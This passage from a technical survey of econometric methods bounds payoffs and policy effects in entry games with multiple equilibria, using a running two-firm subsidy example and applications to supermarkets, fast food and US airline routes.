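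Magnolfi and Roncoroni applied the method to Italian supermarkets to find out whether large malls drive out local stores. A rival supermarket group appeared to reduce a firm's profits more than a mall did. The data rejected strong competitive effects under complete information, but not under weaker assumptions about information. Complete information also implied that removing malls from markets with no other supermarket would substantially increase the highest probability that at least two supermarket groups would enter, whereas under the weaker assumptions the change might or might not bring in more competitors.

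### When firms can see what their rivals did

In many markets, firms can observe their rivals' decisions and respond. Koh argues in the paper on single-profile bounds that mixed equilibria fit such markets poorly. Firms that randomise sometimes enter together when each would rather have stayed out, and the same can happen under correlated play.

*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) proposes Bayes stable equilibrium for these cases. Unlike in Bayes correlated equilibrium, the recommendations are public. Each firm sees the whole recommended profile as well as its own information, and must still want to play its part. When both shocks equal 1 and both firms know it, a public recommendation that both enter fails because each firm knows it would lose 1. The largest possible probability of joint entry falls from 1/3 to 0.

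In the running example, a firm's profit depends only on its own shock and its rival's action. A firm that observes both knows its profit, so the conditions become those of pure Nash equilibrium. The concept differs from pure Nash equilibrium only when a firm is unsure of its own payoff. The firm may then learn from its rival's choice, as when a coffee chain takes Starbucks's arrival as a sign that a neighbourhood is better than its own research suggested.

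Koh used the model to study where McDonald's and Burger King open restaurants in the United States. Under common, strong assumptions about what the firms know, the identified set could be empty, meaning no payoffs could reproduce the data. With no assumption about their information, the set was too wide to be useful. Koh obtained informative results by assuming that McDonald's knows its own payoff shocks accurately while Burger King may know nothing about its own.

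With the same information assumptions, the volume of the identified set under Bayes stable equilibrium was at most 5 per cent of its volume under Bayes correlated equilibrium. Koh measures volume by multiplying the lengths of the projection intervals, which makes the reduction look larger than it is for any single parameter. With eight parameters, shortening each interval to 69 per cent of its length reduces the volume to about 5 per cent.

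### The price of weaker assumptions

The table compares the assumptions in the running example. The middle column gives the largest frequency of joint entry that each assumption allows when β = 0 and Δ = −2. The last column gives the values of Δ that fit the running data if the analyst knows that β = 0 and that Δ is the same for both firms.

| Assumption about play | Highest frequency of joint entry | Values of Δ that fit the data |
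|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 0.014 | −2 |
| Nash equilibrium, including mixed | 0.041 | −2 |
| Correlated equilibrium, all shocks known to both firms | 0.047 | −9.7 to −2 |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium, own shock known | At least 0.114 | From below −40 to −2 |
| Bayes stable equilibrium, own shock known | 0.014 | −2 |

The sets widen towards stronger competition because recommendations can lead both firms to enter even when joint entry is very costly. With known shocks in the central cell, correlated play allows joint entry with probability up to 1/(D/ε₁ + D/ε₂ − 1), where D = −Δ. At D = 2 and shocks of 1, this is the 1/3 found above. This maximum falls slowly as competition gets stronger, and its average over the shocks stays above the observed 0.014 until Δ falls below −9.7.

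With private information, the firms can accept even greater losses. For example, suppose that Δ = −40, that the firm with the larger shock enters whenever at least one shock is positive, and that both firms enter in 1.4 per cent of markets, mainly where both shocks are large. A firm with shock ε is willing to enter if it meets its rival at most a fraction ε/40 of the time. The recommendations can meet this condition while matching all four frequencies.

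This example puts the weaker concepts at a disadvantage because every market has the same observed characteristics. Magnolfi and Roncoroni find that modest variation in these characteristics makes the sets informative in simple games, and that the sets shrink to a point if some characteristics affect only one firm's profit and vary without limit. Koh's fast-food results show that getting informative sets from real data may still require some assumption about information.

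The solution concept should therefore depend on what the firms could see and how easily they could respond. For restaurants or air routes that have operated side by side for years, regret after the fact is a good reason to rule out private randomisation, so pure Nash or Bayes stable equilibrium is easier to defend. For decisions that firms make at the same time and cannot quickly reverse, such as sealed bids, that argument is weak, and the wider sets more accurately reflect what the data can show.

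## Bounding the effect of a policy when payoffs are known

Even an analyst who knows every payoff exactly can often give only a range for a policy's effect, because the game under the policy can have several equilibria. Setting β = 0 and Δ = −2 in the running example leaves equilibrium selection as the only unknown.

### The smallest and largest outcomes

Let S(x, ε) be the set of equilibria under the policy at characteristics x and shocks ε, and let ω(s, ε) be the outcome of interest in equilibrium s, such as the number of entrants or total profit. Kline and Tamer bound the average outcome by

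E_θ[ min over s in S(x, ε) of ω(s, ε) ] and E_θ[ max over s in S(x, ε) of ω(s, ε) ].

The analyst draws shocks, changes the payoffs as the policy would, and records the smallest and largest equilibrium outcomes at each draw. Averaging the smallest outcomes over the draws gives the lower bound, and averaging the largest gives the upper bound. Both bounds are attainable because a selection rule can choose an equilibrium separately at each shock. The calculation is the support function from the previous section with the outcome as the score, except that the score may now depend on the shocks, as profits do.

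Under pure equilibrium, the lower bound for a yes-or-no outcome, such as "firm 1 operates", is the share of markets where the outcome occurs in every equilibrium. The upper bound is the share where it occurs in at least one.

Kline and Tamer allow the policy to change payoffs, add or remove firms, forbid an action or shift the distribution of shocks. The outcome can be the policy's cost to the government or a planner's measure of welfare.

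### A subsidy for firm 1

Suppose the government pays firm 1 a subsidy of 1 if it enters. Firm 1 now enters an empty market when its shock is at least −1 instead of 0, and enters against its rival when its shock is at least 1 instead of 2. Firm 2's thresholds stay at 0 and 2. The central cell, where either firm could be the sole entrant, now covers ε₁ between −1 and 1 and ε₂ between 0 and 2. Its probability rises from 0.145 to 0.462 · 0.381 = 0.176.

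The market is empty with probability 0.269 · 0.5 = 0.134, and both firms enter with probability 0.269 · 0.119 = 0.032. Exactly one firm enters with the remaining probability of 0.833, whichever equilibrium the firms play in the central cell. The expected number of entrants is therefore 0.833 + 2 · 0.032 = 0.898 under every selection rule, up from 0.764.

Equilibrium selection does affect who enters. The share of markets where firm 1 operates in every equilibrium is 0.500, and the share where it operates in at least one is 0.676. The table gives these ranges and three others. Net joint profit is the two firms' profits minus the subsidy payment.

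| Outcome | Before | After | Change if selection may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of entrants | 0.764 | 0.898 | 0.133 |
| Probability that some firm operates | 0.750 | 0.866 | 0.116 |
| Probability that firm 1 operates | 0.310 to 0.455 | 0.500 to 0.676 | 0.045 to 0.366 |
| Probability that firm 2 operates | 0.310 to 0.455 | 0.222 to 0.398 | −0.233 to 0.088 |
| Net joint profit | 1.080 to 1.172 | 0.899 to 1.068 | −0.274 to −0.013 |

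The smallest change for firm 1, 0.045, is the lowest value after the subsidy minus the highest value before it. This change occurs only if firm 1 always operated in the central cell before the subsidy and firm 2 always does afterwards. Data on past entry rule this out. If firm 1 operated in 0.382 of markets before the subsidy, as in the running data, the change is between 0.118 and 0.294.

Data on past entry do not narrow the range for profits. A rule that always picks the firm with the larger shock puts firm 1 in half of the central cell's markets, and so does a rule that always picks the firm with the smaller one. The two rules therefore produce identical entry data, but joint profit is 1.172 under the first and 1.080 under the second.

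The subsidy lowers net joint profit under every pure selection rule because it draws firm 1 into markets where it would lose money without the subsidy or where it displaces a rival with better prospects. Without knowing how equilibria are selected, a planner can support the subsidy if they value the extra entry at more than 0.274 per market and reject it if they value the entry at less than 0.013.

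These conclusions assume that the firms never randomise. Kline and Tamer include the mixed equilibrium in their two-firm example, and including it here changes the totals. If the firms may randomise in the central cell, the expected number of entrants is between 0.729 and 0.779 before the subsidy and between 0.863 and 0.920 after it, so the increase is between 0.084 and 0.191. The range for firm 1's entry stays the same, since the two pure equilibria already have firm 1 entering always or never. Firms that randomise expect to earn nothing, so joint profit could have been as low as 1.002 before the subsidy. The net change could therefore be as high as 0.066, so the sign of the effect on profits is no longer certain.

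### What holding selection fixed would add

An analyst may believe that the firms will keep selecting equilibria as they did before. To see how much this belief adds, suppose that in any market with two equilibria both before and after the subsidy, the firms select the same one both times.

The old and new central cells overlap only where ε₁ is between 0 and 1. In that half of the new cell, past choices carry over. In the other half, where ε₁ is between −1 and 0, the only equilibrium before the subsidy was for firm 2 to enter alone, so past play doesn't show what the firms would do there. Equilibrium selection is still unrestricted in those markets, and the change in firm 1's entry probability lies between 0.133 and 0.278. This is only slightly narrower than the range of 0.118 to 0.294 from observing the starting value.

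Holding equilibrium selection fixed is more useful for firm 2. The ranges for its entry probability before and after the subsidy overlap, so with unrestricted selection firm 2 might enter more often once its rival is subsidized. With selection fixed, its entry probability falls by between 0 and 0.145.

Even a complete selection rule has to be defined on something that the policy leaves alone. Three rules fit the original data exactly:

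- If the firms toss a coin, firm 1 operates in 0.588 of markets after the subsidy, an increase of 0.206.
- If the firm with the larger shock enters, firm 1 operates in 0.527 of markets, an increase of 0.145.
- If the firm that would earn more enters, counting the subsidy as earnings, firm 1 operates in 0.601 of markets, an increase of 0.219.

The last two rules were identical before the subsidy, so no amount of earlier data could distinguish them. The analyst has to argue for one of them from the setting. For example, a war of attrition would favour the firm with the higher profit, including the subsidy, while a planning committee that prefers the better site might ignore the subsidy.

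For some policies, an analyst who accepts a stable selection rule can predict the effect without using the payoffs. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) gives conditions under which reweighting observed behaviour yields the same predictions as solving for the equilibria. Suppose that in some towns firm 1 already has a cheap site worth 1 to it. If the firms select equilibria in the same way in both kinds of town, firm 1's entry rate where it has the cheap site predicts its entry rate elsewhere under the subsidy. The approach works with complete or private information. It can predict averages of behaviour, such as entry rates, but Kline and Tamer point out that it does not extend to welfare.

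A decision-maker may want one number instead of a range. Jun and Pinkse (2020), in *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games*, compare several ways to pick one, including the midpoint of the range and the maximum-entropy prediction, which spreads probability as evenly as the bounds allow. They call maximum entropy "the least of several evils". The choice is a convention, since the data do not favour the chosen number over others in the range. In the subsidy example, the midpoint for firm 1 is 0.588, which is also the coin-toss prediction.

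### Finding the extremes without listing the equilibria

The formula depends only on the smallest and largest outcomes at each shock, so the analyst does not have to find the equilibria in between. Reguant and Pareschi (2023), in *Bounding Outcomes in Counterfactual Analysis*, find these two values by minimising and then maximising the outcome over the players' strategies, with the equilibrium conditions as constraints.

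In an entry game with pure equilibria, the constraints are linear apart from the requirement that each yᵢ be 0 or 1. Let vᵢ(y) be firm i's profit from entering given the others' actions, and let M be a number larger than any such profit or loss. A profile y is an equilibrium exactly when

−M · (1 − yᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(y) ≤ M · yᵢ for every firm i.

The left side requires entry to be profitable if yᵢ = 1, and the right side requires it to be unprofitable if yᵢ = 0. To bound the expected number of entrants, a solver minimises and maximises the sum of the yᵢ at each simulated shock. With 20 firms, each problem has 20 unknowns, whereas listing the equilibria would mean checking about a million profiles. The method also works for three or more competing firms, where iterating from an empty and a full market does not.

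A solver can find and verify the global optimum of a mixed-integer linear program of this kind, so the bounds are exact, though in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the program. If the solver runs out of time but has found at least one equilibrium, it reports how much better an undiscovered solution could be, and the analyst can widen the bounds by that amount. If an exhaustive search finds no solution, the game has no pure equilibrium at that shock.

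A faster option is to let each yᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The bounds remain valid but can be wide. With both shocks equal to 1 and M = 1, the constraints become

1 ≤ y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ 2y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.

Adding them shows that y₁ + y₂ is between 2/3 and 4/3, although every pure equilibrium has exactly one entrant. Correlated equilibrium, whose conditions are linear without any relaxation, gives the same range at these shocks, but there an actual equilibrium attains each extreme, as the previous section showed for joint entry. Koh uses the same approach with Bayes stable equilibrium, computing the smallest and largest expected outcome in each Mississippi food desert market and averaging these bounds across markets.

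Reguant and Pareschi designed their method for harder games, in which firms choose prices or quantities and the equilibrium conditions are curved. They enclose each curve between an upper and a lower line made of straight segments. Every true equilibrium satisfies these looser conditions, so the resulting range contains the true range. Bounding each price or quantity beforehand with the same program narrows the region that the segments must cover, which tightens the range while keeping it valid.

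Their simplest example is a carbon tax on two plants, one large and dirty and one small and clean. For taxes between about $5 and $22, either plant might be the one that closes, and emissions differ substantially between the two cases. A tax of $20 combined with an output subsidy of $16 rules out the equilibrium in which the dirty plant stays, and emissions match those in the cleaner equilibrium under a $10 tax. A policy can therefore be attractive because it removes the bad equilibrium, and comparing a single predicted outcome for each policy would miss this benefit.

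In a pricing example, two firms each have loyal customers and compete for a third group of price-sensitive shoppers. At one value of the shoppers' price sensitivity, the bounds on consumer surplus are 5.12 and 5.13. At a higher value, the firms may either compete for the shoppers or give up on them, and the bounds are 2.15 and 5.62. A standard iterative solver found only the outcome that is better for consumers. The bounds can be too wide because the constraints require only that no firm could gain from a small price change. They allow some price pairs where a firm would gain from a large change, and for some sensitivities the bounds were far apart even though the equilibrium was unique.

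Another application is a dynamic game in which firms' costs fall as they learn from selling and rise as they forget. With slow forgetting, the average bounds on price are 8.84 and 8.87, so any remaining multiplicity hardly affects prices. With faster forgetting, the bounds widen to 4.90 and 9.93. Reguant and Pareschi then add a selection assumption as an extra constraint, that firms do not price below cost once they have finished learning, which narrows the bounds to 6.75 and 9.51. The main limitation is that computing time can grow exponentially with the number of products, consumer types or states.

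### How often selection matters

In the running example, selection determines which firm enters but not how many do. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, found a similar pattern in a game where two identical firms enter and leave a market over time. Each firm gets chances to act at random moments, so the two never move at the same time. The firms pay to enter, receive a scrap value when they leave, and earn less when both are active.

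Blevins and Jeong tried 100 million combinations of profits, costs, discount rates and speeds of decision, and searched for equilibria from at least 5,000 starting points for each. They found one equilibrium in 96.7 per cent of cases and three in 3.3 per cent, but many of these cases describe implausible markets. The share with more than one equilibrium was 16 per cent among cases where one firm can profit but two cannot, firms discount the future at ordinary rates, and decisions are not too rare. This kind of search can miss equilibria, so the true shares with more than one could be somewhat higher.

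In 99.5 per cent of the cases with several equilibria, there were two stable equilibria, one favouring each firm, and an unstable one that treated the firms alike. An equilibrium is stable here if repeatedly updating the firms' values from a nearby point leads back to it. The table shows the median difference in long-run outcomes between equilibria at the same payoffs, across all cases with several equilibria.

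| Long-run outcome | Gap across all equilibria | Gap between the stable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with both firms active | 0.128 | 0 |
| Share of time with an empty market | 0.001 | 0 |
| Share of time firm 1 is active | 0.811 | 0.810 |

They then reduced the entry cost in 10,000 of the cases with several equilibria. After a reduction of 0.25, 86 per cent of these cases still had several equilibria, and after a reduction of 1, 53 per cent did. A lower entry cost makes it harder for a firm to commit to staying in or out, which removes some of the self-fulfilling equilibria. The subsidy in the running example instead enlarges the region with two equilibria, but the firms in that example move only once and commitment plays no part.

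In at least 90 per cent of the cases that still had several stable equilibria after the smaller subsidy, the predicted change in the share of time with both firms active was the same in all of them, though the gap reached 0.342 in one case. The median gap in the predicted change in firm 1's active share was 0.804. An analyst can therefore often ignore selection among stable equilibria when predicting whether the subsidy will increase competition, but not when predicting which firm will benefit.

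The two stable equilibria give the same totals because the firms are identical. Swapping the firms' names turns one equilibrium into the other and leaves every total unchanged. If one firm were larger or cleaner, as in the carbon-tax example, total profit and emissions would generally depend on which firm stayed. Blevins and Jeong make the same caveat.

Nehzati (2026), in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, studies another class of games, in which players choose from continuous ranges without endpoints (open sets) and payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. The paper proves that different pure equilibria of these games typically have different total payoffs. "Typically" here means that almost any small change to the payoffs removes the ties, provided that the allowed changes are flexible enough.

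The proof counts equations. If n players each choose d numbers, a pair of candidate equilibria has 2·n·d unknowns. The first-order conditions give one equation for each unknown, and equal welfare adds one more. A system with more equations than unknowns has a solution only by coincidence, and a small change in payoffs removes that solution. The same argument applies to any fixed weighted sum of payoffs. It also implies that if some equilibrium maximises welfare, it is typically the only one that does.

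Entry games fall outside the theorem because firms choose between two actions, but the running example behaves similarly. In the central cell, joint profit is ε₁ in one pure equilibrium and ε₂ in the other, and with continuous shocks the two are equal with probability zero. The number of entrants can still be the same across equilibria at every value of the shocks, because it does not depend on payoffs once the equilibrium is given. The theorem covers only measures that respond to a change in at least one player's payoff.

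The theorem does not give the size of the differences. In a smooth game with several pure equilibria, the range of total welfare almost always has some width, but that width could be negligible, as it was for prices in the game with slow forgetting. Computing the bounds is the only way to tell whether the differences between equilibria are large enough to affect a decision.

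## Bounding the effect of a policy when payoffs are only partly known

When both the payoffs and the equilibrium are uncertain, each parameter value in the identified set gives its own range for a policy's effect. In the running example, with β = 0 known and the two rival effects unknown, the pairs (Δ₁, Δ₂) that fit the data lie on a curve from (−2.87, −1.02) to (−1.02, −2.87), which includes the pair (−2, −2) used so far.

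### How the two kinds of uncertainty combine

Suppose again that the government pays firm 1 a subsidy of 1 if it enters, and that selection is unrestricted.

| Rival effects (Δ₁, Δ₂) | Share of markets where firm 1 operates under the subsidy |
|---|---|
| (−2.87, −1.02) | 0.432 to 0.573 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.500 to 0.676 |
| (−1.02, −2.87) | 0.613 to 0.718 |
| Anywhere on the curve | 0.432 to 0.718 |

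When only the equilibrium selection is unknown, the range at (−2, −2) is 0.176 wide. When only the payoffs are unknown, and the firms are known to choose between the two equilibria by coin toss under the subsidy, the range runs from 0.503 to 0.665, a width of 0.163. When both are unknown, the range is 0.286 wide. This is less than the sum of the two widths because the region with two equilibria is smaller at the ends of the curve than in the middle.

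The expected number of entrants is much easier to predict. It rises by 0.128 to 0.137 for all payoffs on the curve, because equilibrium selection does not affect it and the payoffs affect it only slightly. Replacing the curve with the outer set from the single-profile bounds widens this range to 0.128 to 0.232 but leaves the range for firm 1 unchanged, so the precision lost by using an outer set depends on the prediction.

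### Why subtracting two ranges gives the wrong answer

Firm 1 operates in 0.382 of markets before the subsidy. An analyst who computes this share as if it were another counterfactual gets a range of 0.277 to 0.487 instead, because the calculation uses the data to find the payoffs but then lets the firms select any equilibrium, including ones that contradict the data at those payoffs.

Subtracting the two ranges gives a change in firm 1's entry of between −0.055 and 0.441. The negative lower bound is not evidence that the subsidy might reduce entry, because it combines the "after" value from one end of the curve with the "before" value from the other, and no single market has both sets of payoffs. The table shows how the bounds change when the analyst accounts for more of what the two situations share.

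| How the analyst computes the change in firm 1's entry | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the two separate ranges | −0.055 | 0.441 |
| Subtract at each pair of payoffs, then take the extremes | 0.036 | 0.368 |
| Use the observed 0.382 as the starting value | 0.050 | 0.336 |
| Also assume that firms stay in the old equilibrium if it is still one | 0.133 | 0.230 |

Only the last row needs an assumption about selection. The others use the same model and data, but the first does not use all the information in them. When the outcome is profit, the analyst usually cannot observe its starting value, so the second row is the one to follow.

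### Predictive distribution sets

Kline and Tamer turn this calculation into a general procedure that starts from an identified set found by any method:

1. Take one parameter value θ from the identified set and compute the range of the average outcome as if the payoffs were known, from the smallest and largest equilibrium outcomes at each draw of market characteristics and shocks.
2. Repeat for the other values in the identified set, and report the lowest lower end and the highest upper end.
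3. To allow for sampling error, draw many identified sets from a posterior distribution (a probability distribution that expresses what the sample says about the set) and repeat the first two steps for each.

Each draw of the shocks produces a set of possible outcomes, so each θ produces a probability distribution over sets. The identified set therefore produces a collection of these distributions, which Kline and Tamer call the counterfactual predictive distribution set. Keeping the whole distribution lets the analyst study individual markets as well as averages, for example by computing the share of markets where profits must exceed some level and the share where they could.

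The result is sharp if the identified set is sharp. Kline and Tamer also show that the posterior converges to the true range as the sample grows, provided the posterior for the identified set converges to the true set. The proof must handle jumps in the set of equilibria when a shock crosses a threshold, as at the borders of the nine rectangles in the entry game. These jumps don't affect the result as long as shocks land exactly on a border with probability zero. The solution concept must also have an equilibrium at every payoff, which excludes pure Nash equilibrium in games like the three-firm circle.

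In Step 1, θ matters only through the players' payoffs. Kline and Tamer therefore solve the games once on a grid of payoffs and look up the answer for each draw at each θ, instead of solving a new set of games for every θ.

### What the airline application found

They applied the procedure to American air routes in the last quarter of 2023, with low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the other. The predictions are for small to mid-sized markets. They estimated the payoffs assuming pure Nash equilibrium and made the predictions under correlated equilibrium. Making the predictions under pure Nash equilibrium instead gave basically the same results.

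One of the five counterfactuals changes nothing, two remove one type of carrier, and two make entry more profitable for one type, by as much as the upper end of the estimated effect of an above-median market size. The table gives the estimated ranges, in per cent of markets except in the last column.

| | Nobody serves the market | Low-cost carriers serve it | Other airlines serve it | Average number of types serving it |
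|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 16.1 | 43.5 | 79.9 | 1.23 |
| No change | 6.2 to 25.9 | 34.8 to 61.0 | 61.3 to 89.3 | 1.05 to 1.43 |
| Without other airlines | 23.6 to 64.0 | 36.0 to 76.4 | 0 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| Without low-cost carriers | 9.3 to 34.7 | 0 | 65.3 to 90.7 | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| Low-cost entry more profitable | 3.0 to 17.4 | 58.1 to 84.5 | 58.7 to 88.9 | 1.25 to 1.66 |
| Other airlines' entry more profitable | 1.4 to 12.1 | 33.3 to 60.6 | 85.9 to 98.2 | 1.24 to 1.55 |

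The range in the second row is wide for the same reason as the "before" range in the entry game. Sampling error adds very little to its width. The 95 per cent credible set for unserved markets, which contains 95 per cent of the posterior draws, is 5.4 to 26.1.

Without the other airlines, more markets would go unserved than the 16.1 per cent in the data. Making entry more profitable for those airlines would leave fewer unserved. The same two changes for low-cost carriers could raise or lower the share of unserved markets, since both ranges include 16.1. Kline and Tamer conclude that the other airlines matter more for keeping small markets served, and that a subsidy to low-cost carriers might raise their profits without reaching many unserved places.

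The data can tighten these ranges further. If each type of carrier lowers the other's profits and they play a pure equilibrium, as the estimation assumes, then neither type could make money alone in a market that nobody serves. Those markets would stay unserved if low-cost carriers were removed, so the share of unserved markets could not fall below the observed 16.1 per cent. The range for "without low-cost carriers" becomes 16.1 to 34.7 per cent. Kline and Tamer call the effect of removing low-cost carriers relatively modest, but the upper end is more than twice the observed share.

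Adding the separate ranges for two payoffs can overstate the range for their sum, just as subtracting them can overstate the range for their difference. With profits scaled so that each type could earn at most 1 if the other were absent, low-cost carriers earn 0.28 to 0.79 in the no-change scenario and the others earn 0.39 to 0.95. Adding these ranges gives 0.67 to 1.74, but total profit ranges only from 0.78 to 1.46, because the payoffs and equilibria that are best for one type are generally not best for the other.

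Kline and Tamer also compare the upper ends, 0.79 and 0.95, and take them as some evidence that competition hurts low-cost carriers more. The lower ends do not support this, because they are about 10 per cent lower with the rival than without it for both types (0.28 against 0.31, and 0.39 against 0.44). Comparing the ends of two ranges also has the same problem as subtracting them, since the ends may come from different payoffs.

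Once the posterior draws for the payoffs were available, all the computations took less than an hour on a mid-range consumer processor and graphics card. They say a naive implementation would have been orders of magnitude slower.

### Treating welfare as one more parameter

The procedure above needs a distribution to draw shocks from. Li avoids simulation by adding the counterfactual to the model itself, which has two kinds of condition. Support restrictions must hold in every market. For example, the observed profile must be an equilibrium at that market's shocks. Moment restrictions must hold on average. For example, each firm's shock must be positive half the time.

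Analysing a policy adds another support restriction and another moment restriction. For the subsidy, the unknowns in each market are the shocks and the profile ỹ that the firms would play under the policy. The added support restriction requires ỹ to be an equilibrium of the subsidised game at the same shocks. The added moment restriction defines the quantity of interest. If τ is firm 1's entry rate under the subsidy, ỹ₁ − τ must average zero. The analyst then finds the identified set for θ and τ together, and the values of τ in that set are the entry rates consistent with the data and the model.

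Because each market keeps the same shocks, the method compares each market with itself before and after the policy. An analyst willing to assume that firms stay in the old equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the policy can add that assumption as another support restriction.

The same approach works for other policies. In Li's example of a merger, the merged firm inherits the better of the two firms' characteristics and the larger of their shocks, then decides alone whether to enter. The data contain no information about a new competitor's shock, so the analyst has to restrict it, for example by assuming that its median is zero.

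The test again uses the support function, with moments in place of action profiles. We give each moment a weight. In every observed market, we choose the shocks and the profile ỹ that maximize the weighted sum of the moments subject to the support restrictions, and we average these maxima over markets. If the parameters are right, the true shocks and profiles give an average of exactly zero, so the average of the maxima cannot be negative. The parameters pass if it is non-negative for every set of weights.

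Suppose the only moment is ỹ₁ − τ, Δ = −2 for both firms, and the distribution of shocks is unrestricted. With a weight of 1, we choose ỹ₁ as large as possible in each market. Firm 1 could enter under the subsidy in every market, even the empty ones, where its shock might be just below 0, so τ can be as high as 1. With a weight of −1, we choose ỹ₁ as small as possible. Firm 1 is certain to stay only in the markets where both firms enter, because elsewhere firm 2 might take its place, so τ is at least 0.014.

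A range of 0.014 to 1 is nearly useless. Requiring each firm's shock to be positive in half of all markets raises the lower end to 0.264. Firm 2's shock is positive in the 0.382 of markets where it operates, so it can be positive in at most another 0.118 of markets, and only there can firm 2 displace firm 1. With logistic shocks that are independent across firms, the range at the same payoffs is 0.500 to 0.676. Most of this precision therefore comes from assuming the shape of the distribution.

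### Why profits can have no upper bound

The problem is worse for profits. When a firm enters, we can infer that its shock exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Suppose firm 1 enters with a positive shock in 1 per cent of markets. If we raise its shock by 1,000 in those markets, it still enters the same markets and its shock is positive equally often, so the model still fits the data and satisfies the median restriction. But its average profit rises by about 10, and larger increases in the shock can make average profit as large as we like. Li proves that total profit under the policy then has a finite lower bound but no upper bound, and that the support-function test gives no upper bound either. A different method of calculation would not help, because the assumptions allow arbitrarily large profits.

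Restricting the variance does help, because a shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ has a positive part that averages at most σ/2. In the running example with β = 0, a firm never earns more than the positive part of its shock. If σ is 1.81, as for the standard logistic, average profit per firm is at most 0.91. Assuming the full logistic distribution lowers this bound to 0.69. For analysts who know the variance of the firm's revenue, Li suggests using it as an upper limit on the variance of the shock.

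The standard proof that the support-function test is sharp also fails when profits are unbounded, because it assumes that the moments have a bound with a finite average. Li shows that the test then describes the moment closure of the identified set. A parameter is in the identified set if some distribution of the unobserved variables satisfies the support restrictions and makes the moments zero. It is in the moment closure if such distributions can bring the moments arbitrarily close to zero, even if none makes them exactly zero.

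The two can be very different if the analyst writes the model badly. Li's example is a regression in which the analyst knows only an interval for each value of the outcome. The simplest case is an average. Suppose every income in a population is between $20,000 and $30,000, so the average must be in that range too. The analyst could instead write the restriction on each person as a moment condition, that the probability of an income in the range equals 1. If one person in 1,000 earns about $75 million and the rest earn $25,000, the average is $100,000 and the condition is off by only 0.001. Giving higher incomes to fewer people can keep the average at $100,000 while bringing the error closer to zero, so $100,000 is in the moment closure, as is any other average. The moment condition contained a hidden support restriction, because a probability of 1 allows no exceptions.

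Li calls a model irreducible if no moment condition contains such a hidden restriction, and proves that no test can then separate the identified set from its moment closure in a finite sample. Suppose θ is in the closure but not in the identified set when the data come from a distribution F. In an irreducible model, another distribution F* satisfies the test for θ with slack. If we replace one market in ten million, on average, with a draw from F*, the resulting mixture also has a little slack, and Li shows that this is enough to put θ in the identified set.

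With probability 0.999, a sample of 10,000 markets from the mixture contains no draw from F* and is therefore just a sample from F. A test that rejects true parameters at most 5 per cent of the time must then reject θ at most about 5.1 per cent of the time under F, and this limit approaches 5 per cent as the share of F* shrinks. The practical advice is to impose equilibrium conditions and known ranges market by market, never as averages.

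Li illustrates the theory with examples but does not apply it to data, so it remains unclear how long the maximisation over shocks would take in a realistic game.

### Cutting the shocks into cells

If market characteristics take finitely many values, the analyst can leave the distribution of shocks unrestricted and still work with finitely many unknowns. Gu, Russell and Stringham prove in *Counterfactual Identification and Latent Space Enumeration in Discrete Outcome Models* that a finite list of cells can replace the continuous distribution without losing any information about identification.

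In the subsidy example with Δ = −2, firm 1's decisions depend on whether its shock exceeds 0 or 2 without the subsidy and −1 or 1 with it. These four thresholds divide its possible shocks into five intervals. Firm 2 has only the thresholds 0 and 2, which give three intervals, so the plane of shocks has 15 cells. Within a cell, the set of equilibria without the subsidy is the same for every pair of shocks, and so is the set with the subsidy.

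*Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (2021) uses the same idea for a single decision-maker and describes each cell by a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each situation the person might face. With m situations there are at most 2ᵐ cells, but many lists are usually impossible. The six thresholds in the subsidy example would allow 64 lists, but only 15 can occur because, for instance, a shock above 2 is also above 0. Gu and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the possible cells efficiently.

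The unknowns are then the probability of each cell, split by which equilibrium the firms play in it before and after the policy. The observed frequencies are sums of these unknowns, and so is firm 1's entry rate under the subsidy. Minimising and maximising that rate are therefore linear programs. They give bounds of 0.014 and 1, the same as the support-function calculation. Additional assumptions enter as constraints. The median restriction raises the lower bound to 0.264, and assuming that firms keep playing their old equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the subsidy raises it to 0.382, the rate before the subsidy.

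The thresholds move when the payoffs change, so the analyst has to solve the program again. Gu and colleagues bound their counterfactuals by solving a sequence of linear programs, and apply the method to an airline entry game and to people's choices of mobile phones. Kline and Tamer point out that the method covers averages of behaviour, such as entry rates, but not welfare. This is because a cell in the example fixes what the firms do but not the size of the shocks inside it, and the top cells have no upper edge.

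### Extrapolating from observed behaviour

The previous section predicted the effect of a subsidy from towns where firm 1 has a cheap site, without using payoffs. The November 2026 version of *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* gives the precise conditions for such a prediction. Let m(x) be the average behaviour observed in markets with characteristics x, and suppose the policy changes x to f(x). The prediction is the average of m(f(x)) over all markets.

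Every player must be able to see the characteristic that the policy changes. The shocks must be independent of the characteristics, or the analyst must have a way to control for the dependence. The selection rule must also satisfy an invariance condition. If a market under the policy has the same payoffs and equilibria as a market without it, the firms must select each equilibrium equally often in both markets.

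This rules out firms that treat a subsidy differently from a natural advantage of the same size. For example, the planning committee that prefers the better site and ignores subsidies would still take the cheap site into account. Firm 1's entry rate in those towns would therefore be 0.601, which overstates its rate of 0.527 under the subsidy.

The method also needs data on markets like those the policy would create. Where these are missing, Canen and Song let the entry rate be anything from 0 to 1. If the policy takes 20 per cent of markets outside the range of the data, and the average entry rate in the others would be 0.5, the overall rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the running data every market has the same characteristics, so the subsidy takes all of them outside and the range is 0 to 1. A model of payoffs can narrow this range. If firm 1 is selected in the central cell with the same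 constant probability before and after the subsidy, its entry rate is between 0.573 and 0.613 anywhere on the curve. The payoffs that make firm 1 less willing to enter fit the data only if selection favoured firm 1, and the two effects largely cancel.

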